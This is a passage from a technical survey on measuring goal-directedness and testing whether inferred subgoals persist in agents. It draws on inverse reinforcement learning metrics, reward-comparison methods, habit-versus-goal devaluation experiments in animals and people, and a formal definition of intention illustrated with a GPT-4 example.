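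In their other experiment, the agent acted suboptimally at a fixed rate. At 10%, MEG for the true reward was only 2.4, compared with 26.1 when the utility was unknown. A likely reason is that π_β gives serious mistakes lower probability than minor ones, whereas these agents were as likely to step off the cliff as to make any other mistake. A low score can therefore come from a wrong model of the agent's errors, even if the goal is right.

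A high MEG score also doesn't show that a goal adds anything to a simple mechanical description. A machine that always goes right gets the maximum MEG for reaching the exit from cell 1, because chance predicts its moves badly. Orseau and colleagues would also compare the goal with the rule "always go right", but MEG leaves that comparison out.

The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy scores the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

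### Policies that many rewards would produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask how well any particular goal predicts the behaviour. They ask whether the policy is of a kind that optimisation tends to produce. One procedure picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and computes an optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

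G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

In the earlier example of a very patient agent with two cells, moving to the second cell was optimal under two-thirds of random rewards. The agent has four deterministic policies, so a random choice picks each with probability 1/4. Two of them move to the second cell, and each is optimal with probability 1/3, so G is 4/3 for each. The other two stay, and each is optimal with probability 1/6, so G is 2/3 for each.

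By this measure, moving is twice as goal-directed as staying, because more rewards favour it. But an agent that stays because it values the first cell pursues its goal just as well. G gives some information about how common such goals are among random rewards, but little about whether this agent has one.

The probabilities are impossible to compute directly in large problems, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each procedure and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns a policy probability p of having come from a random reward, the estimate of G is p/(1 − p). They also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, to favour policies that look far ahead.

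In Xu and Rivera's tests on random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach. Their classifiers could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. A different classifier could do so in a simulated taxi game, but further tests were inconclusive. When Xu and Rivera randomly replaced some of the actions that stayed put in trained policies, the classifier gave a higher probability that the policies came from random dense rewards, although the changes were not optimised for anything. They also tried a version of the method on a language model, using training signals in place of rewards.

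### Whether the observer decides

These measures depend on choices of goals, devices, outcomes and priors. Rajcic and Søgaard argue, with examples of uneven strength, that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively.

In one example, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. All strategies are equally good, so random wandering is optimal, and they argue that this makes the definition behind MEG too permissive. They partly acknowledge that MEG handles this case by giving a score of zero. But zero here means only that the behaviour provides no evidence, and the mouse may still be searching hard.

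Their example of two mice is harder to answer. The mice compete for the same cheese, and each sees what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, the observer must model what each thinks about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Simplifying it requires further assumptions about how the mice reason.

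Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from the raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one kind of probe. The weights determine what a network does, so running it on examples from both tasks should reveal which one it learned.

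Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. For example, the boundary around a person holding a stick can include or exclude the stick. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule linking inputs to outputs does. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can have the goal of setting it to 20°.

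Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Their claim that an observer must choose a frame is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that every frame is equally good. They suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose.

Dennett had already considered the objection that goals are "in the eye of the beholder". He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics, without needing beliefs or desires. If they see only the finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares, they miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. For Dennett, that pattern is real whether or not anyone uses it. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. If two interpretations predict equally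 well, there may be no fact about which is right.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds the condition that a goal should unify cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal may seek food in many ways, set off by different sensations. The goal of getting food captures what these cases have in common, which physiology is unlikely to do. For a simple thermostat, one mechanism already covers every case, so by this standard the goal adds little.

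A follower of Dennett can therefore accept that each score is relative to a model and still call it objective, because anyone who uses the same model and data will get the same score. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, similarly replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Dennett could even agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that a score only measures how well a model fits, and add that having a goal requires nothing more. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the disagreement is largely about what we claim when we say an agent has a goal.

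Suppose someone moves the exit to the other end of the corridor, and a system that used to go right now goes left. The goal of reaching the exit predicts this and the rule "always go right" does not, so all three views allow the observer to conclude that the goal predicts better. Dennett would say that if the goal keeps predicting well across many such changes, the agent really does want the exit. Rajcic and Søgaard would conclude only that the model fits. Abel and colleagues would accept that the system has a goal relative to a stated frame, which includes a boundary and a standard for what counts as pursuing a goal.

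None of this shows that the agent contains a representation of the exit. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that the strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". But Dennett thought that the strategy's success across a wide range of behaviour limits what those innards can be. A simple thermostat's controller could also regulate the water in a tank. If it could detect people shivering, buy fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would be much harder to interpret as controlling anything but room temperature.

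In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo check whether a system's internal state changes as it would if the system held beliefs about its surroundings and acted optimally on them. This is a stricter test than predicting behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. McGregor and colleagues note that when internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs, there is more than one way to do so.

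## Measuring whether inferred subgoals last

A subgoal can predict behaviour better than any simple rule and still stop predicting it a minute later. "Stable over time" has several meanings, and each needs its own measure. An agent that alternates between K and the exit every three moves changes subgoal within each walk but has the same two subgoals every day. Another agent might pursue a single key all morning and never look for one again.

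### Dwell time, agreement and transfer

Dwell time is the number of steps in a row for which the same inferred subgoal stays in force. If a method labels each of T steps with a subgoal z(t), then

switching rate = (number of steps where z(t) differs from z(t − 1)) / (T − 1)

mean dwell time = T / (1 + number of switches).

If the corridor agent pursued K for three moves and then the exit for three, its switching rate was 1/5 and its mean dwell time was 3. The agent might have pursued the exit for longer if the walk had continued. Leaving out such unfinished stretches would make the estimate of mean dwell time worse, because a recording is more likely to end during a long stretch than a short one.

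Many methods return probabilities instead of labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate the probability of going from intention i to intention j as

Λ(i, j) = Σ P(z(t − 1) = i, z(t) = j | data) / Σ P(z(t − 1) = i | data), where both sums run over the steps t.

The expected dwell time in intention i is then 1 / (1 − Λ(i, i)). This estimate needs the joint probability of two neighbouring steps. If K and the exit each have a probability of one half at every step, the agent may have switched constantly, or it may have had one goal throughout that the observer can't identify. PRISM can't represent this difference, because its probabilities for different steps are independent once the trajectory is known. If it gives one of two intentions a probability of 0.9 at every step, the implied switching rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, but a plot of the most probable intention would show no switches.

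The length of a step matters too, because dwell times in steps mean little without it. The labyrinth recordings contain 30 positions per second, and Ashwood and colleagues kept one per second. A mouse that heads for water for six seconds therefore has a dwell time of 180 steps in the original recording and 6 in the reduced one.

Two analyses of the same steps may differ only in their labels, since one may call the exit "subgoal 1" and the other "subgoal 2". A fair comparison uses the relabelling σ under which they agree most:

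agreement = max over σ of (number of steps where z(t) = σ(z′(t))) / T.

Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, divide recordings of meetings into stretches by speaker. In simulations where they know the true labels, they use a standard matching algorithm to find the best relabelling, then count the steps whose labels still differ from the true ones. High agreement can arise by chance. If two analyses independently assign 90% of steps to the same subgoal and the rest to a second, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of steps. Correcting for chance with (agreement − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) turns 90% agreement into a score of 0.44.

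Separate periods contain different steps, so the observer has to compare the subgoals themselves. After fitting m reward functions in each period, the observer computes

distance between periods = min over σ of (1/m) Σ d(r_k, r′_σ(k)), summing over the m subgoals,

where d measures the distance between two rewards, from 0 for the same incentives to 1 for opposite ones.

For different tasks or contexts, prediction gives a more direct measure. Let L(A→B) be the average log-probability per move that subgoals fitted in context A give to withheld behaviour in context B. Then

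transfer = (L(A→B) − L(chance)) / (L(B→B) − L(chance)).

A score of 1 means the subgoals from A predict behaviour in B as well as B's own subgoals do, and a score of 0 means they predict it no better than chance. The score is unreliable if B's own subgoals are only slightly better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Putting rewards into a common form

Skalse and Abate objected that the straight-line distance between two lists of rewards can mislead. In the corridor, where the reward is 1 per step at the exit, adding shaping with a potential of 10 at cell 3 doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but the shaped rewards are 23.3 away from the original ones. The exit reward and its negative are only 4.5 apart, even though the negative makes the agent avoid the exit.

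Ashwood and colleagues had to solve part of this problem to check whether their method recovered the right answer in simulations. Several changes to their reward maps and weights leave the policy as it was: adding a constant to a map, doubling a map and halving its weights, or reversing the sign of both. The order of the maps is also arbitrary. Their alignment procedure deals with each of these:

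1. Try every way of pairing the recovered maps with the true ones.
2. In each pair, reverse the sign of the recovered map and its weights if that brings the weights closer to the true ones.
3. Stretch and shift the recovered map until its lowest and highest values equal those of the true map, and divide its weights by the stretch factor.
4. Keep the pairing with the smallest remaining difference.

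For example, if the true map runs from 0 to 1 and the recovered one from −2 to 6, the procedure divides the recovered map by 8, adds 0.25 and multiplies its weights by 8.

An observer with two periods of real behaviour could use one period's maps as the reference for the other's. But the alignment procedure picks the best of many pairings and gives both maps in each pair the same minimum and maximum, so it makes even unrelated maps look more alike. For comparison, the observer needs to know how well random maps agree after the same alignment.

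The procedure has no step for shaping, since Ashwood and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state. Rewards that depend on actions need one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove shaping by choosing any fixed reference policy, computing its value function V under the reward R, and replacing R with

c(s, a) = R(s, a) − V(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

With "always stay" as the reference policy, the corridor's exit reward becomes 9 for arriving at the exit, −9 for leaving it and 0 otherwise, as it did when "stay" was the anchor action. The version with a potential of 10 at cell 3 gives the same result. In that version, staying in cell 3 earns −1 per step, so V(3) is −10, and the reward of 9 for entering the cell becomes 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. Removing a constant doesn't require a separate step, because adding a constant to every reward is the same as shaping with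 an equal potential everywhere.

Dividing each result by its size removes the scale. The distance d can then be half the straight-line distance between the two standardised rewards. It is 0 between the exit reward and its shaped version, and 1 between the exit reward and its negative. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance of this kind limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

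This standard form depends on the transition probabilities, which complicates comparisons across contexts. The older EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), doesn't use them. It averages over pairs of states drawn independently, including pairs that no single move connects. In the corridor, the average would include the reward for jumping from cell 1 to cell 5. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for transitions so unlike its training data.

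Standardising the rewards also discards how strongly the agent wants something. If a mouse wants water a tenth as much in the second hour as in the first, the standardised rewards are identical, although its behaviour has become much more random. The observer should therefore report the scale separately. When the reward is close to zero, dividing by its size mostly magnifies estimation error, so an agent that has stopped caring about anything may appear to have acquired a new goal.

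### How an analysis can produce stability

Before seeing any data, an observer who assigns a prior probability of 0.05 to switching subgoals at each step expects an average dwell time of 1/0.05 = 20 steps. The data can't change this estimate where the moves don't distinguish between the candidate subgoals, as in the first two cells of the corridor.

The same prior makes brief changes of goal almost invisible. In the corridor model, each move that serves K and not the exit favours K by 36 to 1. Suppose the agent switches from the exit to K for n such moves and then switches back. The odds in favour of this explanation over a series of slips are

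36ⁿ × (0.05/3)² / 0.95².

This is 0.01 for one move, 0.4 for two and 14 for three. The model therefore treats any change of goal that lasts fewer than three moves as more likely to be a mistake, even if the agent often makes such changes. With a switching probability of 0.2, two moves are enough for the model to infer a change of goal.

The assumed error rate has a similar effect, in that an observer who assumes the agent makes more errors will infer longer-lasting goals. Šošić and colleagues note that the softmax coefficient, which sets how reliably the agent picks good actions, strongly affects how finely the method divides behaviour. If the corridor agent makes the right move 98% of the time instead of 90%, with the errors again divided equally among the other four actions, one detour favours a change of goal over a slip by 3.4 to 1, even with a switching probability of 0.05. If it makes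 the right move only 60% of the time, the detour favours a slip by about 10 to 1.

Researchers add these assumptions for good reasons. *Probabilistic Trajectory Segmentation* (2018) describes a model that switched at almost every step, and adds a preference for staying because a meaningful segmentation was otherwise almost impossible to obtain. Fox and colleagues had the same problem with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen label follows a Markov chain and determines what the observer sees. They changed the expected probability of going from label j to label k to

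(αβ_k + κ[j = k]) / (α + κ),

where β_k is the overall popularity of label k, α is the weight given to popularity, κ is extra weight on staying, and [j = k] is 1 if the labels are the same and 0 otherwise. With four equally popular labels and no extra weight, the probability of staying is 25%. If κ is ten times α, it is 93%, which corresponds to a dwell time of about 15 steps.

In one of their simulations, the true probability of staying was 0.98. Without the extra weight, many sequences with rapid switching still had substantial probability after 30,000 rounds of sampling. Adding the weight made the probability of these sequences negligible. The data were the same, so the difference came from the prior.

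Fox and colleagues could defend this prior by checking how long people spoke in 21 meetings where the true speakers were known. Nobody has comparable labelled data on how long mice want water. Fox and colleagues also estimated the strength of the preference from the data instead of fixing it. When they simulated a system with only a 0.4 probability of staying, the model found the rapid switching.

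### Penalties on switching in PRISM

PRISM discourages switching by adding two penalties to the loss that the network minimises in training. With f_k(i) for the network's weight on intention k at step i, and w_k(i) for that intention's responsibility for the observed action, the penalties in the mouse labyrinth were

2.22 Σ w_k(i) |f_k(i) − f_k(i − 1)| + 1.48 Σ f_k(i − 1) log(f_k(i − 1) / f_k(i)), summing over steps and intentions.

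Suppose the network's weights on two intentions change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 in one step. If the responsibilities match the new weights, the penalties are 2.22 × 0.8 = 1.78 and 1.48 × 1.76 = 2.60, or about 4.4 in total. Keeping the same weights incurs no penalty. A Markov chain would penalise a switch this heavily if its switching probability were about 0.012, which implies a dwell time of about 80 steps. The comparison is rough, because the penalties don't define a probability for each sequence of intentions. Spreading the change over many steps also avoids most of the second penalty.

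Sheng and colleagues compare the labyrinth segments under four settings, from no penalty to both penalties. They report that using both produces coherent segments whose boundaries line up with visits to the water port and the entrance. They don't give dwell times or likelihoods for the separate settings, so the comparison supports using both penalties to get readable segments but doesn't show how much of the segments' length reflects the mice's behaviour rather than the penalties.

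They also tried a version with an explicit prior on switching. It predicted behaviour about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. Evidently, a good prediction score isn't enough to tell which assumption about switching is right.

The robot segments are better evidence of persistence in this respect, because both penalties were zero. Other choices could still have lengthened them, such as stopping at four intentions to avoid very short segments. The robot's states also change slowly. An average recording visits only about eight of the 2,048 states and returns to each about seven times. If most of those visits are consecutive video frames, any label that depends mainly on the state will last for several steps. People steered the robot by remote control, so any lasting goals were theirs.

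### Effects of windows, labels and the environment

Some researchers look for stability by fitting subgoals in a sliding window. If 100-step windows overlap by 90 steps and each estimate is an average over independent steps, neighbouring estimates have a correlation of 0.9 even when the agent has no stable subgoal. A 500-step trajectory contains 41 such windows, but only five that share no data.

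Fixing the number of intentions can also hide change. A model with one intention never switches, and a model with two has to represent a third goal as one of the first two. With too many intentions, a model with discrete switches can have two copies of the same subgoal, like Ashwood and colleagues' repeated water map, and moving between them counts as switching even though the subgoal hasn't changed.

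If an environment has only one attractive place, an IRL method infers the same subgoal in every period, whatever the agent is doing. A device that always goes right ends every corridor walk at the exit in cell 5, so the method would infer the exit as its goal each time. The false subgoals that the original softmax formula puts in corners would also recur, because the corners don't move.

Data preparation can have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues found that thirsty mice rarely went back for water once they had turned for home. They used trajectories prepared by Ashwood and colleagues, each running from when a mouse left its home cage to when it returned. A mouse that went home, rested and came out again for water therefore appears as two trajectories, not as a change of intention. Ashwood and colleagues had also grouped the trajectories by similarity, kept the largest group, and made them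 equally long by cutting some short and padding others with extra steps at home. They report little padding, but every added step counts as staying with the intention to go home.

Zhu and colleagues fitted their two-spout model to each mouse starting from the best fit for all the mice together. This gave the intentions the same labels in every mouse, but it may also have made the mice look more alike, because the fitting procedure can settle on a solution near its starting point.

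### Checks, in order

The easiest check is to refit the model with a weaker preference for staying. If quadrupling the prior switching probability cuts the dwell time to a quarter, the dwell time came from the prior. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) compares two models that link hidden states to observations in the same way, but only one has a built-in preference for staying. It attributes any difference in segment quality to the prior. This is the right kind of comparison, but the model with the preference also infers the number of states, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the preference.

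For methods without a prior, the starting values should be tested in the same way. Zhu and colleagues started each fit from ten points, all of which set the probability of keeping the same intention to about 0.95 before random variation. The data could clearly move this value, because in the mice that were not thirsty, the "exploring" intention ended up more likely to switch to "tired" than to continue, which implies a dwell time of less than two steps. Starting some runs at 0.5 would show whether the estimates for longer-lasting intentions also depend on the data alone, and not on the starting value.

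The observer can also assume a different distribution of dwell times. A constant switching probability makes one step the most likely dwell time. *Inference in Hidden Markov Models with Explicit State Duration Distributions* (2012) describes models that give each state its own distribution of dwell times. These models suit an agent that usually pursues a goal for about 15 steps and rarely for only one.

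Next, the observer should fit the subgoals separately in windows that share no data, using fresh starting values for each. Preferably, the windows should have a gap between them. Without one, an agent that is halfway to the water when one window ends will still be on its way when the next begins, so the subgoals inferred from the two windows will match somewhat too closely.

The third check is to run the whole analysis on behaviour that has no lasting goals. One way to produce it is to shuffle the agent's actions among its visits to the same state. In the corridor, this would reorder the "up" and "right" moves from cell 3 without changing the number of each. The shuffle preserves preferences for places but not the order of the actions, so any persistence that remains comes from the method or from the sequence of places. Running the analysis on a scripted agent, such as one that follows the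 left-hand wall, tests whether a simple rule can produce equally stable subgoals.

In the opposite control, the observer programs the agent's changes of goal. Zhu and colleagues' simulated agent had a 30% chance of changing its policy whenever it hit a barrier, and a 50% chance of giving up at the eighth step. Their method matched the true course of the "abandon" intention, while the smooth model of Ashwood and colleagues gave it too much probability before the eighth step and too little after. Varying the smooth model's smoothness setting from 0.01 to 10 made little difference to its predictions when there was enough data, so a badly chosen setting is less likely to have caused the failure.

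The observer should then vary the number of subgoals, merging any whose standardised rewards are nearly identical before counting switches. A result that holds only for three subgoals depends on that modelling choice. Finally, the observer should report the uncertainty in the dwell time as well as the most probable sequence of labels. Showing only that sequence, as a single coloured bar, would hide how much the label of the corridor agent's third move depends on the switching prior.

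### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose researchers record an agent in two sessions in a maze with one water port, and fit three subgoals to each session. Agreement is 1 minus the distance between the two sessions' rewards. All the numbers are invented, and the ranges cover the middle 90 of 100 shuffles.

| Behaviour | Dwell time, switching prior 0.05 | Dwell time, switching prior 0.2 | Agreement between sessions |
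|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 26 steps | 17 steps | 0.84 |
| The same data, shuffled | 19–23 steps | 4–6 steps | 0.79–0.88 |
| A scripted wall-follower | 24 steps | 9 steps | 0.86 |

With the stronger prior, the agent's dwell time is 26 steps, but the shuffled data come close to that because the prior alone implies 20. With the weaker prior, dwell time falls to about 5 steps for the shuffled data, again what the prior implies, but only to 17 for the agent. Most of the agent's persistence in that case must come from the order of its actions. The wall-follower reaches 9 steps without having any goals, so 5 steps is too low a baseline.

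Suppose the agent's dwell time is 17 steps with three subgoals (90% interval 13 to 22), and that fitting five instead reduces it to 11 and the wall-follower's to 6. The researchers can then report that the agent's subgoals last roughly twice as long as those inferred for a simple rule, and that the exact figure depends on how many subgoals they fit.

The agreement of 0.84 between sessions is no evidence that the agent kept its subgoals, since agreement is about as high for the shuffled data and the wall-follower. The water was in the same place in both sessions, so to test whether the agent still wanted water in the second, the researchers would have to move the water port and see whether the inferred subgoal moved with it.

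## When lasting subgoals are evidence of a persistent goal

Suppose an agent has fetched the key from K ten mornings in a row, and the researchers have checked that their fitting method did not create this stability. This shows that the subgoal has lasted, but it doesn't show that the agent has a persistent goal, one that it keeps for itself.

### Other causes of a lasting subgoal

A habit would produce the same record, because an agent that has learned to go up whenever it reaches cell 3 will do so every morning, whether or not it wants what is in K.

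An unchanging environment could have the same effect. If the key is the brightest object in the corridor, an agent that heads for whatever stands out will go to the key every time, without keeping any goal from the day before.

The stability may also come from outside the agent. For example, if the agent is a language model whose input begins every morning with an instruction to fetch the key, the instruction may be the only thing that persists from day to day.

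Or the key may serve many different goals. Suppose the exit is locked, the key opens it, and food, water and a nest are outside. An agent that wants food on Monday, water on Tuesday and sleep on Wednesday needs the key on all three days, so the subgoal of getting the key lasts longer than any of the goals it serves.

An agent's subgoals can also change while its goal stays the same, so unstable subgoals don't refute a persistent goal. Suppose an agent wants only to get outside. On Monday it fetches the key. On Tuesday it still has the key, so it walks straight to the exit. On Wednesday someone has blocked the corridor, and it looks for another way out. An observer would infer a different subgoal each day. If the agent had kept fetching keys on all three days, its behaviour would be harder to explain by a desire to get outside.

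### The argument as a likelihood ratio

The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another. The observer multiplies the prior odds of the two explanations by this ratio to get the updated odds.

Suppose that a persistent goal and a habit would each make an agent pursue the same subgoal, the key, in all ten periods with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so observing this behaviour is no evidence for either explanation over the other. It is strong evidence against some other explanations, though. An agent that picked one of four subgoals at random each period would pick the key all ten times with a probability of about one in a million, so the behaviour favours a persistent goal over random choice by about 940,000 to 1.

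Now suppose someone moves the key, and the agent goes to its new position. If an agent with the goal would do this with probability 0.9, and an agent with only the habit with probability 0.05, the ratio is 18 in favour of the goal. An observer who started with even odds should now be 95% confident of the goal, and one who started at 10% should be 67% confident. If the agent had gone to the old position instead, the ratio would have been 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 in favour of the habit.

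The figure of 18 applies only to a habit of going to a particular place. An agent with a habit of approaching keys on sight would also follow the key. If one in ten habits is of this kind, the probability of following the key under a habit of either kind is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, and the ratio falls to 6.7. Moving the key repeatedly would soon all but rule out the place habit, but the sight habit predicts every result as well as the goal does. The ratio therefore can't rise above 10, and the observer needs a different kind of test to tell the sight habit from the goal.

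### What each explanation predicts

Most of these explanations predict different results when the observer changes one thing at a time. For the locked exit, the table shows whether the agent would still get the key. These predictions hold if the agent knows about each change, another route to K opens when the usual one closes, and any instruction is to fetch the key.

| Explanation | Key moved | Food made worthless | Exit left unlocked | Usual route blocked | Instruction removed | Brighter object added nearby |
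|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal of getting food, with the key as a means | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting goal of having the key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Habit of going to K | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Going to whatever stands out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obeying the current instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A different goal each day, all needing the key | Yes | On most days | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

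No single test separates all six explanations. Moving the key detects the habit but none of the other rivals, and removing the instruction changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent was relying on it. An agent that wants the key for its own sake gets it in every case, so the observer also needs to make the key unattractive, for example by coating it with something bitter.

These answers apply to pure cases. A real agent might act out of habit most mornings and start planning only when something blocks its way.

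### Tests on rats and people

Psychologists have used tests of this kind on animals since the 1940s. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments with a cross-shaped maze. In one version, a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm. It may have learned where the food is or just to turn right, and its behaviour in training is the same either way. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm. The rat turns left into the west arm if it learned the place, and right into the east arm if it learned the turn.

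Most rats go to the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot. The pattern has exceptions, including in some water mazes, and some evidence suggests that only male rats make this shift. But where it holds, a very long run of stable behaviour should make an observer suspect a habit more strongly. Habits triggered by sight also complicated the experiments. In an early version, a single reflective disc marked the direction of the food, and the experimenters moved the disc. Goodman points out that a rat could follow the disc just because it had learned to run towards it.

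Going to the right place doesn't show that the rat still wants the food. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, define an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both what it causes and the value of the result. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, describes similar criteria from Heyes and Dickinson, under which the agent must show that it knows what its behaviour leads to and that it wants the outcome.

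To test sensitivity to value, experimenters use outcome devaluation:

1. Train an animal to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, make the food worthless, either by pairing it with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill.
3. Return the animal to the lever, but deliver no food.
4. Compare how often it presses with how often it would have pressed if the food had kept its value.

If pressing falls, the animal was pressing to get the food. Step 3 is important because, as Balleine and Dezfouli explain, even heavily trained animals soon stop pressing if the lever delivers food they no longer want. Those animals could be learning from the unpleasant result instead of using what they already knew.

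*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* shows how to control for hunger. Before each test, mice had 45 minutes with either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. They consumed about the same amount of each, so fullness was unlikely to explain any difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after consuming the flavour they had earned than after consuming the other one.

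Experimenters test whether a rat is sensitive to cause and effect by changing what a lever does. *The three principles of action* gives the example of a lever that used to deliver food, but now prevents food from arriving when pressed. A goal-directed rat stops pressing it, while a rat acting out of habit continues.

### When the test itself fails

An animal that keeps pressing a lever for food after the food has been devalued may have a habit, but Balleine and Dezfouli warn that it could also be confused or forgetful, or have trouble connecting what it knows with what it wants. The devaluation may also have failed. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever after the experimenters had paired the food with nausea. The same rats went to the food tray less often than rats whose food had not been devalued, which showed that the food had lost its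 value.

The same problem affects research on people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for either one or three days to press keys for pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were worth money. The students then saw a message saying that one of the two would now cost them money. In earlier experiments, researchers had instead let people eat a snack until they were full of it, and had classified most of them as insensitive to its value.

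With money, 66% of the students clearly adjusted their behaviour. The share was 56% after one day and 77% after three, the opposite of what we would expect if repetition created habits. Most of the remaining students adjusted a little, and as a group they rated the devalued picture as less unpleasant than the students who clearly adjusted did. The lower students rated it relative to the other picture, the more they tended to change their behaviour, but the correlation was modest (0.32), so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* had already reported five experiments in which repetition failed to produce habits in people.

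A few failed devaluations can remove most of the evidence for a habit. Suppose an agent continues with probability 0.9 if it has a habit, and with probability 0.05 if it has a goal and the outcome has become worthless. Continuing then favours the habit by 18 to 1. But if the devaluation fails three times in ten, and a goal-directed agent continues with probability 0.9 when the outcome is still valuable, the goal-directed agent's overall probability of continuing is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305. The ratio falls to about 3 to 1. Researchers should therefore check that each devaluation worked on each agent, and not only on average across the group.

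A system can also pass in one condition and fail in another. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people acted out of habit when they had to respond quickly but adjusted when they had more time. This result may depend on the type of test, since *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports different results for devaluation and a task with remapped responses.

Even a clear pass shows only what controlled the behaviour on the day of the test. To support a claim about a persistent goal, researchers have to repeat the tests on different days and in different contexts. An agent that passes on Monday because it wants food and on Tuesday because it wants water was goal-directed both times, but neither goal necessarily lasted.

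### Intending a means and intending an end

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea behind these tests into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

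For an agent that follows policy π, the main condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed at their values under π].

U is the agent's total utility and π̂ is an alternative policy. Y must contain the outcome in question and be minimal, meaning that the condition fails if we remove anything from Y. Minimality excludes side effects such as the destroyed car. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that an agent doesn't get credit for results that would have happened by luck.

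We can apply the definition to the two corridor agents from the first section. One gets a reward at the exit only if it has the key. The other always gets the reward at the exit, plus a bonus for picking up the key, which is 2 in this example. The table shows the value of each choice at cell 3.

| Agent | Up to K | Right | Right, with the key guaranteed | Right, with the key no longer needed at the exit |
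|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the key as a means | 6.561 | 5.314 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Wants the key for itself | 8.561 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

Both agents intend to get the key, because if the key were guaranteed, going right would be better for them than going up. Ward and colleagues want this result because, on their account, an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. To find out which kind of intention an agent has, the observer has to remove the need for the key. The first agent then does better by going right, while the second still prefers to go up.

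An agent can have more than one reason for the same action. If it needs the key for the exit and also gets the bonus, it will still go up after someone removes the need for the key, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the exit was not one of its reasons. The definition handles this by allowing Y to contain several outcomes. But ten possible outcomes form 1,023 non-empty sets, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every minimal set is infeasible.

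Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention that doesn't require the utility function. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent maximises expected utility under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility. Few real systems meet these conditions. Under the behavioural version, anything that adapts can also count as having intentions, including a thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is already warm. The observer therefore still needs the comparison with simple rules in the section on whether a goal explains the behaviour at all.

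Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana" and told it that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". The model hinted at monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user mentioned a monkey. Its subgoal changed while its goal stayed the same. But the instruction remained in the model's input, so the example doesn't show that the model would have kept the goal without it.

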